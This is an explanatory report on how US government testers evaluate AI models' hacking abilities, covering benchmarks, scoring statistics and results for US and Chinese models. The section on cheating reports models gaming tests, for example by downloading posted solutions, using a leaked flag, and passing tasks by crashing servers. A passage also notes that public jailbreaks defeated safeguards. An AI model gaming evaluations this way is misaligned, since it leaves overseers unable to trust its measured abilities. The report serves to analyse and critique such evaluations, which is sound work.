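# What US government testers say AI cyber test results imply

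## Which US bodies test AI hacking ability, and what do their tests measure?

An AI model that can repair a flaw in a program can often attack the program through the same flaw. The US government has tested how well models can carry out such attacks since 2024. Most of the published results come from one small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. Its staff give a model hacking exercises, count how many it completes, and publish the count with their interpretation. The office has had three names since 2023, which makes its record harder to follow.

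### From US AISI to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The institute was part of a global effort to develop best practices for governments that want to reduce AI risks, according to the news article *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* (2025). It signed agreements with large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In late 2024, it tested one model from each of those two companies jointly with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), now called the AI Security Institute.

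On June 3, 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a reform of the office and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The emphasis moved from safety in general to national security and resisting foreign regulation of American technology, but the office continued testing. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, listed duties at the time that included voluntary agreements with AI developers and work on guidelines for measuring and improving security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), President Trump's AI Action Plan of the same year also assigned CAISI to study the most advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them.

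"CAISSI", the name in press reports since October 2026, refers to the same office. It stands for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls the center "recently renamed" and traces it back to the AI Safety Institute. The new name matches an executive order of September 29, 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump directed all departments and agencies to use "superintelligence" or "SI" instead. The word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but in the office's name it means ordinary commercial AI, so the term "CAISSI evaluation" does not imply that the tested model exceeds human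 ability.

The office's duties hardly changed when it was renamed a second time. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office will lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors and other covert behavior in foreign systems, and coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and none of its listed duties gives it power to demand a model or stop a release.

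The office receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the office into law. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House.

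On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that gives a second body, the National Security Agency (NSA), a role in testing models. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, summarizes the order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA are to develop a secret benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). The NSA will use it to decide which new models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Outsiders can examine the tests that US AISI and CAISI have described in print, but not this benchmark.

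### How a test runs

US AISI and UK AISI describe the procedure in their 2024 report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software tools inside a sandbox, a virtual computer that keeps its actions away from real targets. For hacking tasks, the sandbox runs Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. The model can run commands and Python scripts, edit files, and use Ghidra, a program that turns compiled software back into readable code.

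The test then runs as a loop. The testers' software sends the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes one action. The software converts the proposal into a command, runs it in the sandbox, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. This continues until the model submits a correct answer or reaches its limit, which in the 2024 US tests was 100 messages with one tool call each.

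Most of the exercises are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the solver must retrieve a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system or file. Grading is easy to automate because the software only has to check the string. The grading is also crude, because a model that finds the flaw and writes an attack that almost works scores zero, the same as a model that made no progress.

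Scores depend on this test setup as well as on the model. In 2024, cutting the allowance to 15 messages sharply reduced every model's success rate, although halving it from 100 to 50 lowered the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate by less than 1%. The testers tuned their prompts on separate development tasks before the main run but still expected real users to discover techniques they had missed. They also spent far less per task than a human expert would cost. Both points suggest that a model could do better than its score.

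Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the leading American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the American capability scores are for versions that ordinary customers cannot buy. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. CAISI ran it on its own servers, and anyone who does the same can also remove its safeguards.

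### Pass@1 and Pass@10

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail on the next. US AISI therefore ran every challenge ten times and reported two figures. If there are $N$ challenges and the model solves challenge $i$ in $s_i$ of its ten attempts, then

$$\text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{10}, \qquad \text{Pass@10} = \frac{\text{number of challenges with } s_i \ge 1}{N}.$$

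Pass@1 is the average success rate per attempt. Pass@10 is the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in ten attempts.

OpenAI's o1-preview solved a challenge called "Delulu" in one attempt out of ten. The fastest human team at the original competition took 75 minutes to solve it. The challenge counts as solved under Pass@10 but only as 10% under Pass@1. A model with a steady one-in-ten chance will succeed at least once in ten attempts only about 65% of the time, so "Delulu" could easily have gone unsolved if the whole test had been repeated.

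US AISI and UK AISI justified the more generous measure by noting that, on many tasks, a user can quickly check whether an attempt worked and try again. That is reasonable for someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer, but less so for an intruder in a live network, where nine failed attempts may alert the owner before the tenth succeeds.

The testers also computed a standard error for these figures by dividing the standard deviation of the per-challenge scores by $\sqrt{N}$. With $N = 40$ challenges, it was between five and seven percentage points on Pass@1. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of challenges, since the model might have scored higher or lower on a different 40. More attempts at the same 40 would not reduce this part of the uncertainty.

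### The five tests

Cybench, the main US cyber test in 2024, is a public collection of 40 CTF challenges from four professional-level competitions. The challenges cover codebreaking, websites, digital forensics, reverse engineering and attacks on compiled programs. Each is listed with the time the first human team took to solve it, from two minutes to almost 25 hours, which gives a rough scale of difficulty. A model solves a challenge by submitting the flag. Because the challenges are public, a model's training data may include solutions, a problem that testers call contamination.

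CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real software, rather than solve puzzles. The flaws come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. By July 2026 CAISI classed both Cybench and CVE-Bench as historical benchmarks and used them only to trace how capabilities had changed over time.

For current models, CAISI used a harder benchmark called CTF-Archive, listed in its results as CTF Archive Diamond. It consists of 285 difficult CTF challenges that CAISI selected from a training platform at Arizona State University. The score is the percentage of challenges the model completes. The benchmark has seven times as many challenges as Cybench, so its average is steadier, but the challenges are still puzzles designed to be solvable.

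ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model can build exploits, which are code or input that use a flaw to make a system do what it should not. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Because the patch shows where the flaw is, the test measures the ability to exploit known flaws but not the ability to find unknown ones.

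ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags per exploit for partial progress. The model earns the first flags for reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. It earns later ones for reading and writing memory at will, and then for redirecting the program's flow of instructions. The final step is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that the model captured across all 41 flaws, which is easy to misread because it includes partial progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution on a single flaw.

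"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and attempts a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI gave it up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and recorded the average step it reached and how many of its ten attempts it finished. The range has no active defenders or defensive software, no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm, and a route that its builders put there on purpose, all of which make the attack easier than it might be on a real company's network.

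CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the test-taker's ability and the questions' difficulty together. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would succeed about 91% of the time if it scored 400 points higher. The scale can be used to compare models that took different sets of tests, but it doesn't show which skills produced a model's score.

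### Four claims that one score may support

Suppose a new model captures 40% of the flags on ExploitBench and an older model captures 30%. People may make four different claims based on these results, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is that the model solves these tasks. The score directly supports this claim, but only for the agent, allowance and 41 flaws used in the test.

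Testers can claim that the new model is better than the old one only if they also treated the two alike and the gap in scores exceeds the error. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI had tuned their agents to Claude models and gave every model the same number of attempts regardless of price. They warned that the tuning could produce arbitrary differences between models, and that their figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". This objection matters more for CAISI's later reports on Chinese models, because their main purpose is comparison.

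Testers call the help a model gives an attacker uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do without it. A test in which the model works alone doesn't measure this. Measuring uplift requires comparing people of known skill who have the model with others who don't, on targets that resemble real ones. US AISI and UK AISI listed activities that the 2024 US tests left out, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing malware, moving through a corporate network and evading detection. They also called the competition times in Cybench only a rough proxy for typical human performance. The method for measuring uplift is unsettled, and NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating it.

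The largest claim is that the model raises the risk of harm. Even if a model would certainly help an attacker, how much it adds to the danger depends on whether equally good tools are already free to download, whether defenders use it to repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and whether it gives thousands of people a rare skill. Sandbox tests don't measure these factors. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that judging the size and probability of risks requires considering a range of factors they had not examined, and that their results should not be read as showing whether a model is safe to release. They next wanted evidence from outside the test on how attackers misuse models in practice and what defenders manage to do with the same abilities.

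## What did US AISI say its 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 showed?

US AISI found no clear sign that either model it tested in 2024 was better at hacking than models already available, except that OpenAI's o1 was better at codebreaking puzzles. It published the results with UK AISI in two reports, one in November on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one in December on o1. The institutes tested both models before release and shared their findings with the developers, but published each report only after the model was out.

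Both reports are now dated. UK AISI had only two expert-level tasks when it tested o1. In UK AISI's 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### The scores

US AISI and UK AISI reported that the upgraded Sonnet scored 32.5% on Cybench, against 35% for the best reference model. Reference models are already available models that testers run on the same challenges for comparison. These are Pass@10 scores, which count a challenge as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The gap is one challenge, and US AISI described any difference between the new model and the best older ones as smaller than measurement error.

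The next month's data support this. When US AISI reran the older models for the o1 report with slightly altered agent software, the two versions of Sonnet swapped ranks.

| Model | Challenges solved, November 2024 | Challenges solved, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | not tested | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 14 of 40 (35%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
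| o1-preview | 14 of 40 (35%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 40 (30%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

o1 had a bigger lead, 45% against 35%. It solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three that none of them did, all in cryptography. US AISI and UK AISI list its success on each: ten attempts out of ten on "Permuted", three on "Partial Tenacity" and one on "noisy-crc". On Pass@1, the average success rate per attempt, the lead was narrower, at 34.5% against 29.8%.

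The institutes interpreted these results cautiously. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, US AISI and UK AISI's web summary of the report, reports that o1 performed largely on par with the reference models in every area tested except the extra cryptography challenges.

Experts from US AISI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA also read transcripts of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks. The report's US cyber results include scores but none of these opinions, so an outsider can't tell whether the experts saw something in the transcripts that the scores don't reflect.

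UK AISI ran 47 challenges of its own, sorted by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. In November, the upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the non-expert tasks and 36% of the apprentice tasks, compared with 82% and 29% for the best reference model. In December, o1 solved 79% of the non-expert tasks, compared with 90% for the upgraded Sonnet.

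The o1 report gives two different scores for o1 on the apprentice tasks. Its summary gives 46%, level with the best reference model, but its results section gives 36%, against 46% for the upgraded Sonnet. The web summary also gives 36%. With either figure, o1 was not ahead on these British tasks, although it was ahead on the American ones.

### How much a lead of four challenges proves

The 40 Cybench challenges include 14 that both o1 and the best reference model solved, 22 that neither solved, and four that only o1 solved. Only those four tell the two models apart. Suppose the models were equally good in general. Then each challenge that just one of them solved would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like a coin toss. The probability that all four would go the same way is

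$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125,$$

where the 2 allows for a clean sweep by either model. This is an exact sign test, and the calculation is the author's own, not the institutes'. Two equally good models that split four challenges would produce a sweep one time in eight, so the lead is weak evidence that o1 was better at such challenges in general. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference significant.

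Whether the difference counts as significant depends on the test used. A common shortcut divides the average difference by its standard error and treats the result as following a bell curve. For the same four challenges, it gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would count as significant. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this shortcut for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions because it usually understates the uncertainty. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

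o1 solved "Permuted" in all ten attempts while the four reference models failed every time, so its ability to solve that challenge is not in doubt, but its lead might not carry over to other challenges. The evidence from "noisy-crc" is weaker, since o1 solved it only once. Without that success, the models would differ on three challenges and $p$ would rise to 0.25. These numbers fit the institutes' reading, that the models were roughly equal except in cryptography, better than a claim that o1 was the stronger hacker.

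### What the institutes declined to infer

US AISI and UK AISI called the results a partial assessment of a model's capabilities at one point in time. They would not say whether a model was safe, how large its risks were, or which model suited a particular use.

The testers had practical reasons not to rank the models. Giving every model the same number of attempts put cheaper ones at a disadvantage, since a user could afford to run them more often. The testers also tuned the agents differently in each test. In November they favored Claude so that they would not miss a large jump in the new model's ability, which makes the upgraded Sonnet's failure to beat o1-preview more convincing. In December they adapted the agents to o1, which had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and those fixes may account for some of its lead.

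The reference models had the more limited purpose of helping judge what a new model adds to what is already available. If a new model does no better than one that has been public for months, releasing it probably gives attackers little they did not already have. That argument depends on what the tests cover, because a model could match its predecessors at CTFs and still be much better at something the tests leave out.

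US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) defeated the built-in safeguards in most of US AISI's tests. But the institutes wrote that this result alone could not determine the model's risks, since a developer may have other protections in place.

### Why the scores may be too low

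The institutes spent little on each task, had each model for only a limited time before release, and tried one basic type of agent. The o1 model kept solving challenges late in its allowance of 100 messages, after the other models had mostly leveled off, so a longer allowance might have widened its lead.

Later work supports the warning about spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares attacking and defending agents, finds that success on Cybench rises steadily as the budget per challenge increases.

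Agent design can matter even more. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites success rates of up to 40% reported by the creators of InterCode-CTF, another CTF benchmark. A later team reached 92% after working on its agent for five weeks. Petrov and Volkov propose paying outside teams to compete for the best result, so that an official estimate does not depend on one group's ideas.

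Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that most audits, including the o1 report, test a fixed agent, while a real attacker would keep improving it. US AISI varied the number of attempts and messages, but it did not let the agent refine its own instructions or methods, nor did it retrain the model on its successes. With eight hours of computing on a high-end chip, Wei and colleagues raised an agent's score on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% over its starting score.

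The institutes had already conceded much of this by warning that their results might understate what the models could do. The experiment also has limited relevance to o1, because Wei and colleagues used an open-weight model and challenges from a competition for high school students. OpenAI's customers did not have o1's parameters, so they largely could not retrain it, although they could still improve the agent around it. The criticism applies most strongly to anyone who treats 45% as a ceiling, which the institutes did not do.

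### Why the scores may mislead about real attacks

A score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Cybench consists of self-contained puzzles, and the upgraded Sonnet did much worse on UK AISI tasks that required it to plan and carry out a longer operation, failing all eight of those at apprentice level or above.

UK AISI also tried helping the model, as a human accomplice might. In one task with three flaws, the upgraded Sonnet consistently found two but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with extra hints. In another, the model failed to write a working exploit even after the tester supplied the right strategy and an outline of the code. These were only a few tasks, but they suggest that in 2024 a model could often describe an attack it could not carry out.

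The human comparisons are rough as well. The solving times listed for Cybench come from teams of different sizes, and one of the four competitions counted only its top eight teams. The times also predict o1's results only loosely. o1 never solved "SLCG", which took the fastest team 29 minutes, but always solved "Permuted", which took 42 minutes.

Contamination could inflate the scores too. In November, UK AISI found slightly lower scores on its private challenges than on its public ones, which is consistent with contamination, but it had too few tasks to be sure. CAISI later found models cheating on Cybench.

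### What evidence would support stronger conclusions

US AISI put observation of deployed models first, because records of use and misuse would help show what a test score means in practice. Testers had no such records in 2024, but if they knew what attackers and defenders had done with a model that scored 35%, they would have some basis for judging the next model that scored 45%.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, use phishing to show how far ability and harm can diverge. Language models write convincing phishing emails, and many researchers expected a surge in phishing after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reports in 2023. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the email may never have been what limited phishers, though slow adoption could also explain the figures. Their view is close to US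 AISI's, since they argue that measuring ability can't show risk without evidence on who adopts a tool and how much damage they do with it.

US AISI also asked for better tests, with harder and more realistic tasks, a wider range of attack skills, and trials in which an expert works with the model. It wanted controlled comparisons with humans and a more systematic way to choose how many attempts and messages to allow, including a comparison of costs. These changes would improve the measurement of the models' abilities, but would not show whether attackers use those abilities.

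### Is the caution justified?

Some researchers think testers should also estimate the risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that AI testers measure abilities without connecting them to harm. They asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group would successfully create malware, given the hardest Cybench challenge its model could solve. Their estimates rose from a starting point of 25% with no model to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. The reference points for the models of the time came from the o1 report.

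These numbers record what some experts believed, but they are weak evidence about the world because only seven experts answered every question, they disagreed widely, and the estimates cover one step of a six-part attack scenario. Later risk models have similar problems. The simplest method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that a model's overall Cybench score is the share of challenges it solves, starting with the easiest and going in order of difficulty. o1's record on "SLCG" and "Permuted" does not fit that assumption.

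In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI agreed that turning test results into risk assessments requires detailed modeling of how harm would occur, and said it had begun this work. But it said such modeling often requires highly sensitive information about attackers, and that nobody should make strong claims based on automated tests alone. It also thought the science was too new for an outside tester to certify a model as safe.

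Stein-Perlman (2025) makes a different complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which is that AI companies conclude from test results that their models are safe without explaining how the results show it or what result would change their minds. The first criticism doesn't apply to the institutes, since they drew no conclusion about safety, but the second applies in part because neither 2024 report specified a cyber score that would have been cause for alarm. UK AISI said in *Early lessons* that it eventually wanted to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold. Without such a threshold, a government could learn from the o1 report that the model had solved four more puzzles than the next-best model, but not whether that called for any action.

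## What did CAISI conclude from its tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models?

CAISI concluded that every Chinese model it tested between September 2025 and July 2026 was worse at hacking than the best American models of the time. The Chinese models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). CAISI's scores support its conclusion, but the size of the gap depends on the test and the American model used for comparison.

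### DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its first comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's summary, the performance gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models were also easier to hijack and jailbreak.

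CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and published the scores in December beside the earlier ones. CVE-Bench uses known flaws in real software, while Cybench uses competition puzzles.

| Model | Country | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | US | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 50.5% | 40.0% |
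| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 26.7% | 16.7% |

The phrase "over 20%" understates the gap between DeepSeek V3.1 and the best American model on each cyber test, which was 30 points on CVE-Bench and 33.5 points on Cybench. Opus 4 had the best score on CVE-Bench, and GPT-5 had the best on Cybench. On Cybench, Opus 4 beat DeepSeek V3.1 by only 6.9 points, or about three challenges out of 40, and scored below gpt-oss, which OpenAI gives away. US AISI's standard errors on Cybench in 2024 were five to seven points, so a different set of challenges might have erased Opus 4's lead over DeepSeek. The scores therefore don't show that leading American models in general were far ahead at hacking puzzles.

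CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 in every domain, "in particular cyber and mathematical reasoning". In cyber, Kimi scored 13.8 points higher on CVE-Bench and no higher on Cybench. Kimi's gains were largest in cyber and mathematics, though CAISI's wording could mean they were smallest there. Its software engineering score rose by 1.4 points.

CAISI uses its own version of CVE-Bench, which combines some of the public tasks with private ones, and it has described results on 15 of them. If the published scores come from the same 15, Kimi's 13.8-point gain over DeepSeek V3.1 amounts to about two tasks. That is weak evidence that Kimi is a much better hacker, so CAISI's cautious wording is reasonable.

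CAISI also wrote that Kimi had advanced the frontier for open-weight models. In cyber, this was true on CVE-Bench, where Kimi beat gpt-oss by 8.3 points, but not on Cybench, where it trailed gpt-oss by 9.5 points.

### Did the models cheat?

In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its past tests for cheating. Its staff built a tool that uses a language model to read the transcripts, then checked each successful case by hand. They found two kinds of cheating on the cyber tests.

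On Cybench, some agents looked up the answers online, where competitors often post solutions after a contest. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted what it found. CAISI identified three such instances for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3. It found none for the two DeepSeek models in those logs, R1 and R1-0528, so this kind of cheating raised only the American models' scores. Agents also found a flag that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file. Many tried to guess flags from clues in the prompt, but this never worked.

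On CVE-Bench, several models passed tasks without using the intended flaw. The grading software checks whether the target server has reached a certain state, such as no longer responding, but not how the model caused it. One task required GPT-4o to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. Opus 4, o3, o4-mini and o1 also passed some tasks without using the intended flaw.

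The answers GPT-5 found online can't explain its lead over DeepSeek. Three of Cybench's 40 challenges are worth

$$\frac{3}{40} = 7.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If GPT-5 lost all credit for three challenges, its score would fall from 73.5% to 66%, still 26 points above DeepSeek V3.1. The score would fall less if GPT-5 had looked up the answer in only some of its attempts at each challenge. Opus 4's 30-point lead on CVE-Bench is more fragile because it equals four and a half tasks out of 15.

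These calculations show only how much cheating on this scale could matter. CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, with different numbers of attempts per model. The logs may not come from the runs behind the published scores. CAISI also warned that its tool could have missed cases.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

By 2026, CAISI was stating the gap between countries as a length of time. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and reported that it was about eight months behind the frontier. To calculate that figure, CAISI had to put models with different test records on one scale.

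CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory, the method from educational testing. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$, where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then rescales them so that a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of success.

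GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The ratio of their odds is therefore

$$10^{(1260 - 800)/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14.$$

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 61% chance. CAISI gives each model's score a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's odds of solving the task are between about 11 and 18 times DeepSeek's.

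CAISI converts the gap from points to months by fitting a trend line for each country through the models that set a new national record for ability, then comparing when the two lines reach the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. A lag in months depends on the pace of progress as well as the gap in ability, so if American models improve faster, an eight-month lag means a larger difference in what the models can do.

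The eight-month figure measures ability across five equally weighted areas, so cyber counts for only one-fifth of it. The other four are software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The only cyber score CAISI listed for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI used results from a subset of the challenges and filled in the rest with the statistical model, which assumes that a single number describes an AI model's ability across all tasks.

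The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI answered that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That protects against picking tests on which the Chinese model did badly, but it doesn't show which set of benchmarks better measures useful ability. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were private enough for it to call them uncontaminated, and neither tests hacking.

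UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a shorter lag for cyber alone. On 70 short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older. UK AISI put the general lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It described the lag as time for defenders to prepare, when they can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

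One British result doesn't fit that range. In "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models of its time. This implies a lag of more than seven months on that network. UK AISI gave less weight to cyber ranges like this one because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. A model may also get stuck on a range because it can't sustain a long plan, not because it lacks a hacking skill.

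### GLM-5.2 and rankings that change with the test

In its July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber ability. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June, and about level with Opus 4.6, which came out in February. That is a four-month lag behind the frontier in hacking, the same as UK AISI found on its short tasks. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was nearer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

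The scores on the two current cyber tests, with their standard errors, were as follows.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

GLM-5.2 came last of the four models on both tests, which supports CAISI's statement that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But the gap varied widely. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 was nine points behind Opus 4.8 and 31 behind GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, those two models were less than three points apart, so GLM-5.2 trailed them by similar margins.

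The order of the top two models also depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by 4.9 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond but trails it by 16.5 on ExploitBench. The first gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The second is more than ten times its standard error. So Mythos Preview was probably better at building exploits, but neither model was clearly better at capture-the-flag challenges.

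The standard errors for ExploitBench are probably too small, though. They match the usual formula for a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with $n = 1{,}968$, which is 41 flaws times 16 flags times three runs. This is an inference from the numbers, as CAISI doesn't describe its calculation. The formula treats each flag as an independent trial, but a model that can't make the program crash is unlikely to capture the flags for controlling it. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. That differs from the earlier result by 2.6 points, nearly three of the published standard errors, and the joint assessment doesn't explain why.

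GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.6 only on the combined scale, which draws on older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench as well as CTF-Archive-Diamond. On CTF-Archive-Diamond alone, Opus 4.6 scored 46% in the earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, about seven points above GLM-5.2.

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help an attacker. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it didn't refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks unless the request is openly malicious.

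### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only a few tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates drew on several benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview rank in a different order depending on the test, so Kimi K3's position might also change with more tests.

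| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws leading to arbitrary code execution | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of "The Last Ones" | not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

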